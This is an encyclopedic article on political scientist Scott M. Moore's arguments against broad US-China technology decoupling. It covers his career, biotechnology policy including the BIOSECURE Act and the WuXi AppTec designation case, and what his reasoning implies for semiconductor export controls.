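# Scott M. Moore on US-China technology competition and the limits of decoupling

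## Who Scott Moore is and how he defines competition with China

Scott M. Moore is an American political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. He studies China, climate change and emerging technologies. These technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology, are developing quickly, and the rules for them are still unsettled. Moore is a critic of decoupling, the deliberate cutting of trade, investment, research or personnel ties between the United States and China, wholly or in chosen sectors.

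Moore acknowledges the rivalry. He has called Chinese espionage and theft of intellectual property rampant, and he has advised the Pentagon. He favours strict controls on a short list of technologies and more openness for everything else. Much of his disagreement with advocates of decoupling is about how long that list should be.

### Career and writings

Moore comes from Louisville, Kentucky. At 16 he left for an international boarding school in Hong Kong, one of several "fortuitous accidents" that he credits with leading him to China (Baker 2022, *Can China stop climate change?*). He graduated from Princeton in 2008, held a Fulbright fellowship at Peking University and earned a doctorate in politics at Oxford in 2013. His early research was mostly about water, and his first book, *Subnational Hydropolitics* (2018), examines why regions within a country fight over shared rivers.

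In 2015 and 2016 Moore worked on the State Department's China desk, where he alone covered environment, science, technology and health. In an interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2022), he recalled that giving one person so many technical subjects had sounded "somewhere between laughable and downright dangerous". It was the year before the Paris climate agreement, and governments were also fighting an Ebola outbreak. Many Obama administration officials hoped that working together on such problems would steady relations with Beijing and draw China further into the international system. Moore now says this hope has failed, at least for now, and he wrote *China's Next Act* (Oxford University Press, 2022) largely to find out why. A 2021 note on ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, gives the book's working title as *Rethinking China's Rise*, with a subtitle about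 new ways to compete and cooperate.

After leaving the State Department, Moore spent two years at the World Bank working on projects in China and East Asia, then moved to the University of Pennsylvania, where he has directed China programmes since 2018. He also consulted for the US military's Indo-Pacific Command from 2020 to 2024 and was a senior adviser in the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2024 and 2025, according to his curriculum vitae of April 2026. At the Pentagon he worked on China and strategic competition, according to Just Security's *Scott M. Moore*. His curriculum vitae lists a book, *Leapfrog: China's Long Quest to Become a Technology Superpower*, as "in development".

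He has written very little about AI chips. The eleven journal articles he selects for his curriculum vitae all concern water, climate or energy, and the most recent compares the American and Chinese lithium-ion battery industries. He covers biotechnology, which he regards as a special case, in his commentary, including a 2019 *Foreign Policy* article on China's biotech boom, a 2020 piece on gene editing with Mahlet Mesfin, and a 2022 essay with Abigail Coplin against closing the United States to Chinese biotech. Biotech industry reporters have also interviewed him often. The closest titles on computing and telecoms are a December 2018 *Washington Post* article about the fallout from the Huawei affair and a 2022 *Lawfare* article asking whether China can escape an "innovation trap". No title in the list mentions semiconductors. The list is a selection, so he may have written about them elsewhere,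 but any firm view on chip controls attributed to him is mostly an inference from his work on other fields.

### Decoupling, export controls and the measures since 2018

Governments can bring about decoupling in many ways. Jon Bateman's *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (Carnegie Endowment, 2022) lists the American methods, including export and import controls, limits on investment in both directions, telecoms licensing, visa bans, financial sanctions and prosecutions. Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers, or require a license for it. They especially affect dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses.

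Chinese firms commonly described as "blacklisted" can face different American restrictions. SenseTime, an AI company, and Hytera, a maker of two-way radios, were both among the firms that Washington had restricted most by 2022, yet they had no restriction in common. Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, faced nearly all the restrictions on both firms and some that applied to no one else. Bateman also stressed how much discretion American law gives officials, who need only invoke "national security" or "the public interest" to block a transaction.

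The main steps between the trade war and the chip rules were these:

- **April 2018.** The Trump administration planned tariffs on the high-tech sectors in "Made in China 2025", Beijing's industrial strategy. It also moved against sales of Huawei equipment by American telecoms carriers and barred ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker, from buying American components for seven years, as The Week's *How America can win its tech war with China* reported. The administration lifted the ZTE ban that summer.
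- **June 2018.** The State Department shortened visas for Chinese students in some high-tech fields. In the same year Congress barred the Pentagon from funding researchers who take part in China's talent-recruitment programmes, a provision that ChinaFile's *How to Be a Chinese Scientist without Being China's Scientist* called "murky".
- **August 2018.** Congress passed a new export control law and widened the government's power to screen foreign investment.
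- **January 2019.** American prosecutors announced criminal charges against Huawei. Two historians of technology, Daniels and Krige (2019), in *The Fight Over High-Tech Supremacy Isn't New*, set the case beside earlier American struggles over technology.
- **May 2019.** The Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which obliges suppliers to get a licence before selling American technology to the company.
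- **October 2022.** The Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips.

Chinese analysts saw the early measures as parts of a single containment strategy. In *Seizing Core Technologies*, Segal (2019) described how Beijing responded by putting more money and effort into home-grown "core technologies", protecting its supply chains, and looking for other foreign suppliers. Restrictions can therefore speed up the self-reliance they are meant to slow, although Segal was writing too early to measure how far this had gone. Kennedy, in *America's Advantages*, cites research finding that the impact of controls also depends on the nature of the technology and the world market for it, which is a reason to judge decoupling one technology at a time.

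Bateman sorted the American debate into three camps. Restrictionists think technology ties are zero-sum and tend to favour Beijing, so they want deep cuts. Cooperationists think the ties mostly benefit the United States and doubt much of the case for cutting them. Centrists, including Bateman, want a few precise restrictions and large public investment at home. Moore's proposals from 2019 and 2020 look much like the centrist programme, but his view of who benefits from the ties, which matters a good deal to his argument, is closer to the cooperationist one.

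### Competition without decoupling

In the interview of 15 September 2022, three weeks before the chip rules, Moore said that people who discuss China talk constantly about cooperation and competition but seldom say what either word means, so he tried to define his terms. Bateman similarly complained that officials use the phrase "technology competition" for very different aims.

Moore defines cooperation as an exchange that the parties value for its own sake, apart from any material gain, and from which they expect to benefit more or less equally. In competition, neither condition holds. The two countries still trade and talk, but each tries to "make sure that our side gains more than the other side". Moore thinks competition in this sense is the realistic frame for now. Weeks before the interview, Beijing had suspended climate talks with Washington in retaliation for House Speaker Nancy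 Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and he took this as proof that diplomats could not keep shared problems separate from the wider rivalry.

This definition of cooperation is narrow. Two governments that buy solar panels from each other's factories only because the price is good would count as competitors under it. The definition's advantage is that it separates whether two countries have a tie from why they have it.

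A simple example, not Moore's own, shows why competing does not require decoupling. Suppose a research partnership or a line of trade is worth 5 units to the United States and 3 to China, which puts the United States ahead by 2. Cutting the tie would eliminate both countries' gains and the American lead, so a government that wanted only to come out ahead would keep it. If the figures were reversed, cutting the tie would remove an American deficit of 2 but also give up 3 units of benefit. Washington might do that, or it might first try to change the terms to get a larger share of the gain.

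Under Moore's definition, whether decoupling is justified in a given case depends on who gains more. He said in the interview that in most material areas the United States has gained more from interaction, trade and investment with China than it has lost, and more than China has gained. He offered no figures, and he acknowledged significant harms, including forced technology transfer and intellectual property violations. Someone who accepts his definition but rejects his estimate could consistently hold the restrictionist position.

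The estimate is hard to check because the two sides' gains come in different forms. An American company's profit on an export is easy to count, but the export's military value to China may be impossible to count and may also be much larger. This problem is most serious for dual-use goods and least serious for areas such as building codes or urban planning, where Moore sees room for cities and states to work together. The arithmetic also holds only if China's gain stays at zero after the cut. This favours Moore, because Segal's account suggests that Beijing would spend heavily to replace what it had lost. If it succeeded, the United States would have given up its own gain for a temporary advantage.

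### Investing at home

A country that aims to gain more than its rival can either hold the rival back or improve its own performance. In his early writing on the subject, Moore strongly prefers improving one's own performance. He published "The Best Way to Compete with China" in *The New York Times* on 1 February 2019, and he set out the argument at length in *In dealing with China, the U.S. can draw on a Cold War lesson*, an op-ed in The China Project from the same period of the trade war.

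The lesson comes from Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957. The United States responded by founding NASA and passing the National Defense Education Act, and American investment in research and development grew by about 10 percent a year over the next few years. When the Soviet Union later fell behind, it turned to espionage. In the late 1980s, Congress commissioned a report on the leakage of technology. According to Moore, the report warned that American policy was "in danger of overcorrecting". It advised stronger export controls on a small number of "keystone technologies", such as process control equipment that could enable entire industrial processes, while taking care not to damage allied economies.

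Moore wanted the same division for China, with targeted protection for core proprietary or classified technologies and openness elsewhere. He proposed an automatic green card (permanent residence) for every graduate student in science, technology, engineering and mathematics at an American university, more public money for basic research, and a stronger role for technologists in making policy. He expected these to do more for the United States than higher tariffs or fewer visas for Chinese students.

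The Cold War record supports only part of this. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, the Western allies' joint system of export controls against the Soviet bloc, agrees with Moore that controls are costly and strain alliances. It also finds that they failed to keep key technologies from Moscow, and that China is a more adept target. But it finds that CoCom's controls grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged allies to defect. Even if a short list of keystone technologies is the right policy, it may be very hard to keep short.

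In April 2019 Moore argued for investment again, in a *Wall Street Journal* piece written with Penn colleagues Ezekiel Emanuel and Amy Gadsden. They wrote that America's lead in science and technology "has been significantly eroded" and urged the country to meet China's "strength with strength" by investing in innovation, according to Penn Today's *How the U.S. surrendered to China on scientific research*. The summary on Moore's website, *Book a talk*, says that big federal investments in AI, gene editing and quantum computing would show that Washington was serious.

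Ten months later, on 13 February 2020, Chhabra, Moore and Tierney published *The Left Should Play The China Card* in *Foreign Affairs*. They addressed it to American progressives, who they thought were too uneasy about great-power rivalry to see its uses. They argued that Americans have accepted higher taxes, more public spending and wider civil rights when they faced a foreign rival. The federal budget rose from $6.8 billion in 1938 to $98.3 billion in 1945, and Soviet advances brought large increases in science spending. Republicans who block most new spending had already made exceptions for China. In 2018 both parties backed a new development agency, with authority to spend up to $60 billion, to counter Beijing's Belt and Road programme of overseas construction. Chhabra, Moore and Tierney concluded that progressives could win money for research, universities and immigration reform by presenting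 all three as ways to compete.

The essay first calls for more research funding, arguing that the United States "must double, if not triple" federal spending on research and development. Federal investment in basic science and research was about $66 billion in 2017, roughly 1.7 percent of the federal budget and half of what it had been in the 1960s. Doubling or tripling that figure would mean spending $132 billion to $198 billion a year. The essay also calls for an easier path to citizenship for students, graduates and entrepreneurs in critical fields. It argues that the United States can match China's output of science and engineering graduates, which rose from 360,000 in 2000 to more than 1.7 million in 2015, only by drawing on talent from the rest of the world. It criticises Trump's tariffs and trade restrictions and proposes no export controls of its own.

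The essay's political strategy carries a risk that Moore and his co-authors partly saw. They warned against xenophobia and urged restraint, recalling the internment of Japanese Americans and the McCarthy era. But if Congress funds laboratories out of alarm, it can restrict trade and visas for the same reason. Bateman observed in 2022 that restrictions kept multiplying even though Washington had turned towards investment. Chhabra later ran technology policy at the National Security Council under Joe Biden, whose administration issued the October 2022 chip rules. The same people can clearly favour both investment at home and export controls, so the essay is weak evidence of what Moore himself thinks about controls.

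In testimony to the House science committee, Sargent put federal spending on research and development at $172.3 billion in 2023, out of a national total of $940.0 billion. This is a broader measure than the essay's $66 billion, so it does not show that Washington met the target. Much of the total goes to dual-use fields, and Sargent described these investments as targets for China. On that view, a bigger research budget in an open system gives Beijing more to take. In the op-ed, Moore proposed guarding the core technologies closely and relying elsewhere on an open system's speed in developing and commercialising advanced technology, which the Soviet Union never matched.

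American policy on foreign talent has since moved away from Moore's advice. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, argues much as Moore did that the American advantage lies in attracting, keeping and employing foreign researchers, and finds that recent policies have narrowed this openness. Chinese enrolment in American higher education peaked at 372,000 in 2019, the year of Moore's green-card proposal. Simon concedes that limiting access may weaken China.

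## Biotechnology: the case against shutting out Chinese firms

Biotechnology means engineering living cells, or using what they produce, to make medicines, crops and materials. Moore has argued against decoupling more fully in this field than in any other, mainly in an April 2020 policy brief for the Brookings Institution and an April 2022 ChinaFile essay with the sociologist Abigail Coplin. In the brief, he assessed how strong China was in biotechnology. In the essay, he and Coplin argued that biotechnology differs from chips and telecoms in ways that make blocking Chinese firms a poor policy.

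### The 2020 forecast

*China's role in the global biotechnology sector and implications for U.S. policy* (Moore, 2020) described a well-funded industry with few original discoveries. Some estimates put Chinese government investment in life-sciences research above $100 billion, and venture capital and private equity firms added about $45 billion between 2015 and 2017. Chinese drug makers raised their annual research spending from $5.5 billion in 2014 to $7.5 billion in 2017, which was still low by Western standards. The Swiss company Roche alone spent about $11 billion in 2018.

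Moore relied largely on Chinese sources to show that Chinese research was weak. The Ministry of Science and Technology had admitted that China "lacks original scientific discoveries and disruptive technologies". Chinese applicants filed nearly half of the world's patent applications in industrial biotechnology from 2012 to 2014, but only 112 overseas. Inventors seldom pay for foreign patents unless they expect to sell abroad, and Moore took the low number as a sign of few breakthroughs. He noted one clear exception, CAR-T therapy, which treats cancer with a patient's own modified immune cells. Chinese work on it was at least as advanced as American, thanks to cheaper manufacturing and quicker approvals.

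Moore concluded that there was "little reason to believe on current trends" that the United States would lose its edge, although he expected the gap to narrow. He thought the larger danger lay at home, in declining public investment and reduced mobility for researchers. American public funding for biotechnology research had fallen from $33.6 billion in 2010 to $27.7 billion in 2015.

### Entry barriers and knowledge networks

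Moore and Coplin begin their ChinaFile essay by contrasting biotechnology with semiconductors and telecoms, where companies need expensive equipment and manufacturing expertise that is hard to acquire. They argue that biotechnology has low barriers to entry and that many of its main discoveries happen in public. Scientists in several countries contributed to CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, and knowledge of it spread freely across borders through journals and laboratories. Moore and Coplin conclude that no single invention keeps a firm or country ahead for long. A government that wants to hold back a rival therefore has no obvious bottleneck to close in biotechnology, though it may have one in chips.

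They next argued that progress in biotechnology depends to an unusual degree on knowledge networks, the cross-border ties among researchers, firms and universities that spread ideas and skills. They cited two decades of studies that found that working with foreign partners improves researchers' output, especially in biotechnology and in collaborations between Americans and Chinese. The studies' results may partly reflect the fact that good researchers find foreign partners more easily. As a contrasting case, they cited Japan, which has struggled to build a biotech industry and has few links to global clinical research networks.

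Moore and Coplin argue that Chinese and American companies also need each other. China's large population of patients makes clinical trials quick and cheap, and the results help inform American drug approvals. Companies on both sides license each other's drugs, and some, such as the cancer-drug maker BeiGene, operated internationally from the start. Moore and Coplin therefore argue that blocking Chinese firms from the American market would do little to stop China's rise, and that Americans would lose talent, ideas and technologies and "risk falling behind."

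Their main example is the mRNA vaccine against COVID-19, which gives the body's cells instructions for making the coronavirus's spike protein. The immune system then learns to recognise the protein. The protein changes shape easily, so vaccine designers needed a way to keep it in one shape. Wang Nianshuang, a graduate of Tsinghua University in Beijing, made a key contribution as a postdoctoral fellow in Jason McLellan's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin. Pfizer and Moderna both built on this work.

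This is good evidence for letting Chinese scientists work in American laboratories. It is much weaker evidence for letting Chinese companies sell to American customers, because a ban on those companies would not have kept Wang out of Texas, though a visa restriction might have.

Moore and Coplin also used vaccines to show how short a lead can be. By April 2022 a Chinese mRNA vaccine was finishing its last large trials, and it stayed stable for seven days at room temperature, an advantage in poor countries. But Americans had been receiving the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines since December 2020, and sixteen months is a long lead in a pandemic. One of the Chinese vaccine's developers was a research academy of the People's Liberation Army, so the example also shows how closely military and commercial medicine can mix in China.

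The claim about entry barriers fits discovery better than manufacturing. A small team can edit genes, but making a complex drug to a regulator's standards takes factories, skilled staff and time. In testimony to a US congressional commission, *How China's Biotech Is Changing Global Ecosystems*, Groenewegen-Lau (2025) cited an estimate that replacing Chinese production capacity would cost $18 billion upfront and $12 billion a year in labour. These manufacturing barriers make cutting ties more expensive, as Moore would expect, but they can also make a supplier hard to replace, which is what advocates of decoupling fear.

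### The restrictions and remedies they proposed

Moore and Coplin still supported some restrictions. In the ChinaFile essay, they backed a ban on exporting biomedical equipment to Chinese entities involved in human rights abuses. Chinese authorities had collected genetic data from Uyghurs and others without informed consent, and journalists had reported that police used the databases. Moore and Coplin also wanted a thorough investigation of links between Chinese biotech and the PLA.

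Moore and Coplin wanted Washington to be tougher on data and press for reciprocal access. In 2018 Chinese officials shut down several foreign collaborations, including one between Peking University and Oxford. Since 2019 China has required foreign companies and universities to seek state permission before using Chinese biomedical data, while Chinese firms can draw on a national health system with records on hundreds of millions of patients. Moore and Coplin thought American policymakers worried too little about this imbalance and too much about Chinese firms gathering data abroad.

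They made three recommendations:

- Adopt a coherent national biotechnology policy, with more money for research and training and easier immigration for scientists. They opposed programmes like the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against technology theft that many people saw as xenophobic.
- Invest in biomedical data, with common standards, privacy protections and wider access to datasets held by allies.
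- Give researchers and industry leaders a larger voice in policy.

Industry leaders understand the science, but many also save money by using Chinese suppliers, a conflict of interest that was not discussed.

In the brief, Moore had also proposed a regular, high-level dialogue between the two governments on biosafety (preventing laboratory accidents) and biosecurity (preventing deliberate misuse). It would build on existing track-two dialogue, unofficial talks between experts or former officials of the two countries. Participants would work on securing dangerous microbes and the DNA templates that could be used to build a virus. Moore compared this to earlier cooperation on nuclear security. He argued that terrorists with cheap gene-editing tools threaten both countries, and that the 2018 scandal over gene-edited babies in China had shown how much other countries depend on Chinese safeguards.

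Most objections to his views on trade don't apply to this proposal, since a government can restrict a company and still discuss laboratory safety. Biberman (2024), who regards much Chinese biotechnology as dual-use, likewise warned of an accidental pandemic and a genetic arms race. The harder problem is that Beijing might not take part candidly. Moore admitted in 2020 that it was unclear whether Beijing was open to cooperating on COVID-19.

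### Genetic data, military links and drug ingredients

The security case against Chinese biotech concerns what Beijing could learn, what its army could use and what it could withhold.

Much of the worry about genetic data centres on BGI, a Chinese genomics company that gathered data from millions of prenatal tests in China and abroad. In the ChinaFile essay, Moore and Coplin replied that the collection did not appear to be illegal, that testing companies everywhere build datasets this way, and that BGI is more open about some of its data use than certain competitors. This is their weakest reply, because critics fear what the Chinese government might demand from BGI, and a comparison with other companies' practices cannot settle that concern. Moore himself had described in 2020 how Washington forced a Chinese firm to sell its majority stake in an American health-data network because officials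 feared the data could help Beijing recruit Americans with access to sensitive information as spies.

Moore and Coplin's answer on military links is better, but incomplete. They observed that BGI's work with the PLA included research on hearing loss, which the Pentagon also funds, and that much military medicine is innocuous. That is a fair objection to treating every joint project as a threat, but it gives officials no way to identify the projects that are threats. Chinese policy makes this task harder. Groenewegen-Lau described a plan for "military-civil fusion" that set up shared laboratories where PLA researchers could use subsidised civilian facilities on demand. Moore and Coplin were more convincing when they called fears of genetically enhanced soldiers "wildly exaggerated", because the science was nowhere near that point.

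They did not address the concern about drug ingredients, which Moore had raised in the brief without offering a remedy. Christopher Priest, a Pentagon health official, told Congress in 2019 that a Chinese cutoff could cause severe shortages of medicines for civilians and troops, The Wire China reported. Low entry barriers would not help patients while American factories were still being built. But stockpiles and second suppliers would address the danger more directly than a ban on Chinese firms, and a sudden ban could cause the same shortages.

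In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress had asked in 2022 for advice on keeping America's lead, published the most official statement of the security case. *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) warned that the United States was "falling behind in key areas", about a year after the commissioners had judged it still ahead. The commission proposed a two-track strategy to "make America innovate faster, and slow China down". It wanted the federal government to spend at least $15 billion over five years, and Congress to stop companies that work with national security agencies or the health department from using certain Chinese suppliers.

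Moore would accept most of the first track. The commissioners, like him, wanted to attract foreign talent, and they were willing to work with China on biosafety "where prudent". They disagreed with him about slowing China down. Burnham and Yang (2025), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, called blocking China while investing at home "a near-perfect recipe" for American innovation. Moore and Coplin would answer that blocking China damages American innovation.

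The commission's evidence may overstate American dependence on Chinese firms. It stated that 79 percent of the American biopharmaceutical companies in a trade survey "depend on" Chinese firms for at least some of their manufacturing. The Wire China reported that 79 percent of respondents had contracts with Chinese manufacturers, but a company with such a contract may also have other suppliers. Groenewegen-Lau gave a more worrying figure, that American companies would need two to eight years to duplicate the capacity elsewhere.

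### WuXi AppTec and the BIOSECURE Act

The commissioners called WuXi AppTec the biotech equivalent of Huawei. WuXi researches, tests and manufactures drugs for other companies, and has helped make Pfizer's COVID-19 treatment and a leading cystic fibrosis drug. In early 2024 American intelligence officials reportedly told senators that it had passed American intellectual property to Beijing without consent. WuXi has called the claims against it unfounded.

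The BIOSECURE bill of 2024 would have barred recipients of federal money from working with WuXi AppTec, its sister company WuXi Biologics, BGI and two BGI subsidiaries. Moore told The Wire China that Congress's attention to biotechnology was largely positive, and he noted that American firms could do what WuXi does. But he said the bill would raise the cost of biomedical research, and he questioned whether "the cure is worse than the disease". He also predicted that universities would adopt the federal funding rules as general policy, so that many researchers would lose access to WuXi even for work without federal money.

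The House passed the bill, but it did not become law that year. A revised version became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. It names no companies but requires the White House budget office to publish a list of "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December 2026. Once the restrictions take effect, federal agencies may not buy biotech equipment or services from a listed company, hire contractors who use them on federal work, or let grant money pay for them. American firms may still use a listed supplier for purely private work.

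According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update*, a law firm's guide, the restrictions will probably start in August or September 2028. Most existing contracts then get five more years. Contracts with BGI and its affiliate MGI don't get the extra time, because the Pentagon had already listed both as Chinese military companies when the law passed.

The Pentagon added WuXi to that list in June 2026, and WuXi sued. On 7 August the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), suspended the designation because officials had misread their own evidence. They believed that a state-owned defence company's investment fund held 5.32 percent of WuXi, when WuXi shares had actually made up 5.32 percent of the fund. WuXi put the fund's real stake at about 0.001 percent, a figure The Wire China had published two years earlier. Officials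 also treated WuXi as a partner of military-linked universities and a PLA hospital in studies where the records listed it only as a third-party laboratory. The judge remarked that the same reasoning might make the University of Michigan a Chinese military company.

The case supports Moore and Coplin's complaint that Washington mischaracterises threats from Chinese biotech, but it does not clear WuXi. The ruling was preliminary and concerned only the Pentagon's stated reasons, and the judge left room for a new designation on better evidence. The Pentagon removed the company from its list in November, according to Yicai Global's *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From 'Chinese Military Company' List* (2026). WuXi may still appear on the December list. The judge described a Pentagon listing as a precondition, but Greenberg Traurig points to a separate paragraph under which the budget office can name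 a company that is controlled by a hostile government and poses a security risk.

Moore's warning about side effects has held up well. Within weeks of the June listing, although no BIOSECURE restriction was yet in force, American customers had paused projects, cancelled a collaboration and moved work to competitors. Two customers cited the need to keep or obtain government funding. Moore had spoken of universities rather than companies, but both had the same reason to go further than the law required.

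WuXi kept growing despite the losses. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026) reports that WuXi's revenue rose 38.6 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Much of that revenue must have come from contracts signed before the listing, and the court suspended the designation after two months, so the figure is weak evidence of what a lasting ban would do.

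### China's rise since 2020

China has advanced faster than the 2020 brief suggested. By Groenewegen-Lau's figures, Western companies signed licensing deals worth a record $41.5 billion for Chinese drugs in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2023, and large drug companies found 28 percent of their new outside drug candidates in China. In 2023, 29 percent of new clinical trials worldwide involved a Chinese site, compared with 17 percent for North America. The St Andrews Law Review puts biopharma licensing between the United States and China at about $137.7 billion for 2025, up from less than $5 billion in 2020. These licensing totals include royalties and payments due only if a drug succeeds, so much of the money will probably never be paid.

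Original research remains a relative weakness for Chinese biotechnology. In a survey that Groenewegen-Lau cited, only 10.5 percent of the drugs that Chinese companies licensed abroad were the first of their kind, and the rest improved on known approaches. But from 2019 to 2023, Chinese universities employed about 30 percent of the world's most-cited life-science researchers, slightly more than American universities did.

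Judgements still differ on who leads overall. *The Battle for Biopower* (2025), an event held by the think tank CNAS, described the United States as the leading power in biotechnology, with China ahead in synthetic biology and biological manufacturing. Crowley (2025) also thought the United States was still ahead, but only just. The NSCEB commissioners wrote in *U.S. vs. China* (2026) that China was carrying out the commission's recommendations faster than Washington was.

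Moore's forecast has not failed outright, but it was too optimistic about the American lead. He expected the gap to narrow, and by 2025 serious observers disagreed about whether any gap remained in important parts of the field. He had made the forecast conditional on American funding and openness to foreign researchers, which partly defends it, but much of the change came from Chinese reforms that were already under way when he wrote. Beijing began aligning its drug rules with international standards in 2017, and Chinese companies could soon run early trials for about a third of the American cost.

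China's biotechnology industry rose while most of its foreign ties were still open, so its rise does not prove that blocking China would fail. Many of its leading drug developers trained in the United States and then went home. Its companies also rely on foreign buyers, since China made up only about 4.8 percent of the global biotech market in 2024, compared with 35 percent for the United States. Private funding for Chinese biotech had dropped to 28 percent of its 2021 peak. Groenewegen-Lau expected Chinese drug development to continue without Western licensing money, but to "grind rather than glide". If he is right, Moore and Coplin underestimated how much a block could slow China.

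Their claim that shutting out Chinese companies would hurt the United States has grown stronger, however. When China had few original drugs to offer, Americans would have lost mainly cheap trials and manufacturing. Now they would also lose a large source of new medicines. Groenewegen-Lau, who takes the military risks seriously, expected that losing China's cost advantage would slow drug innovation worldwide.

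In June 2026, Representatives John Moolenaar and Debbie Dingell introduced the Biotech Investment National Security Act, which would have the government screen American investment in Chinese biotech and licensing deals with Chinese companies. The bill may soon test the case against shutting out Chinese firms more directly than the BIOSECURE Act. Licensing deals supply Chinese companies with money and American companies with drugs, so restricting them would hurt both sides.

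## Chips, Huawei and Chinese innovation: what Moore's reasoning implies for export controls

Moore does not appear to have directly assessed the American chip controls. The best guides to what he might think are his argument about biotechnology and a November 2022 essay on why China struggles to innovate.

### Huawei and the tech war

On 1 December 2018, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, in Vancouver at Washington's request. In his curriculum vitae, Moore (2026) lists a *Washington Post* essay of 17 December 2018, "The Huawei fallout leaves companies and countries with an impossible choice". The title suggests concern for third parties that might have to choose between the United States and China, but it does not show whether he thought Washington was right to act against Huawei.

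Kaiser Kuo, a podcast host, recommended Moore's essay at the end of the Sinica Podcast episode *Huawei and the tech cold war*. The episode partly discussed whether foreign governments could trust Huawei. One argument was that a company working in 170 countries could not survive as an arm of the Chinese state, but that Huawei now had to "prove a negative". That debate is about whether to buy Huawei's equipment, while export controls limit what American companies may sell. A government could ban Huawei from its phone networks and still let it buy chips, so even a firm view from Moore on buying Huawei's equipment would not settle his view on export controls.

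On 6 September 2023 Moore spoke at a seminar in Copenhagen. His curriculum vitae calls the talk "The U.S. - China tech war", but according to the programme, DIIS's *China's next act and the US-China tech war* (2023), he spent his 25 minutes on his book. Yang Jiang then covered China's response to the tech war, and Douglas Fuller covered American semiconductor security, before all three held a half-hour discussion. Moore also lists press appearances in a March 2023 *Nature* article on China's pursuit of scientific self-reliance and a November 2023 *Washington Post* article on "the next front in the tech war". These show that he follows the subject, but they don't establish a position on chips.

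### The innovation trap

In *Can China Escape the Innovation Trap?*, Moore (2022) argued that China could not have both economic creativity and tight political control, and that Xi Jinping appeared to have chosen control. The essay came out in Lawfare, an online law and national security publication, about five weeks after the October 2022 chip rules.

Moore began with China's economic troubles, including plunging exports, a property crisis and a shrinking workforce. He thought China could overcome them only by creating new products and technologies. But innovation depends on habits that a government cannot simply mandate. Researchers must be free to fail and to speak their minds, and they benefit from chance encounters with people in other fields. Moore gave X-ray technology, penicillin and Post-it notes as examples of what these encounters can produce.

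Xi was moving in the opposite direction. He had promised to expand Communist Party cells in universities and private companies. These cells often enforce party discipline. He had also cracked down on business leaders. In 2020 Jack Ma, perhaps China's most successful technology entrepreneur, had to abandon a huge share offering after reportedly offending Xi.

Moore argued that China was already behind, noting that it had not reached the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, a yearly ranking of countries' capacity to innovate. He also cited an index of early-stage biotechnology innovation that scored China at 0.3 and the United States and Europe at 1.5. He concluded that China was unlikely ever to beat the United States at "producing breakthrough innovations" if it kept putting control first.

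Moore conceded, however, that China has such a large economy and so much talent that its firms and researchers would probably keep getting more innovative "despite Beijing's policies rather than because of them". His forecast was therefore about breakthroughs and growth across the whole economy. The following April, in the *Los Angeles Times*, he and Derek Scissors predicted a China that was "effectively just running in place".

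Moore's evidence did not fully support his conclusion. China ranked 11th in the 2022 index, which is high for a middle-income country. The stories about penicillin and Post-it notes show that chance meetings can help, but not how often closed societies make discoveries by other means. Sputnik, which Moore cited in 2019 to argue for more American research spending, came from a far more closed society than Xi's China. The Jack Ma case is better evidence, because other founders could see what happened to him.

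### From entry barriers to chip controls

In the Lawfare essay, Moore mentioned restrictions on foreign technology only as one of China's economic troubles. He neither defended nor criticised them.

As Moore and Coplin observed, chipmaking has high entry barriers that biotechnology lacks, so a government that controls the equipment can delay a rival for years. Moore's reasoning about biotechnology therefore leaves more room for export controls on chips than for restrictions on biotechnology itself, though this is an inference from his work, not a policy he has stated. His Cold War lesson also supports this inference, since chipmaking machines closely resemble the "keystone technologies" that he thought deserved strict protection.

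The inference is strongest for chipmaking equipment. If Washington withheld finished chips but sold China the equipment to make them, Chinese firms could eventually produce their own replacements. The inference is weakest for AI models, which are more like gene-editing techniques than chip factories because developers publish many of their methods and some let anyone download the finished model.

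Moore could accept all this and still oppose many of the controls, because he wanted a short list and the chip rules have grown. ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022), which appeared three weeks before the October rules, warned that limits on older chipmaking equipment would hurt American firms and might do little damage to Chinese innovation. It recommended pushing the technological frontier forward instead, which is close to what Moore had urged since 2019. He also wrote in the Lawfare essay that a stumbling China would make it harder for every major economy to recover. On that view, a control that weakened Chinese growth in general would also hurt Americans.

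The United States also has no monopoly on manufacturing skill. On the Sinica episode, Paul Triolo, an analyst at the Eurasia Group, said that Foxconn could easily find 30,000 engineers for an iPhone factory in Zhejiang but had struggled to staff a plant in Wisconsin. Making advanced chips is much harder than assembling phones, but a country with that many engineers is well placed to learn how.

### The forecast after four years

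WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, covers 139 economies in its *Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026). China came tenth for the second year running and the United States third, according to Yicai Global's *China Retains 10th Spot in WIPO Ranking of World's Most Innovative Economies*. China has risen only one place since 2022, but its entry into the top ten removes one of Moore's main pieces of evidence.

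Other figures in the index are mixed. In *保持全球前十 全球创新指数折射中国创新活力*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Liu (2026) quoted WIPO's chief economist as saying that China ranked far higher than its income per person would predict. China also had 25 of the world's top 100 innovation clusters, more than any other country. But Jin (2026) reported in *中国位居2026全球创新指数第十* that the United States had 12,752 start-ups in fields such as chips, robotics and quantum computing, while China had 3,466. The index combines about 80 indicators, including research spending and high-tech trade. It measures general capacity, so it cannot show who will produce the next breakthrough.

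AI is a harder test for Moore's forecast. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) compared China with the G7 and its partners in each part of the AI industry. They judged the two sides level in AI models, while the G7 group dominated in semiconductors and cloud computing. China led in energy and dominated in critical raw materials.

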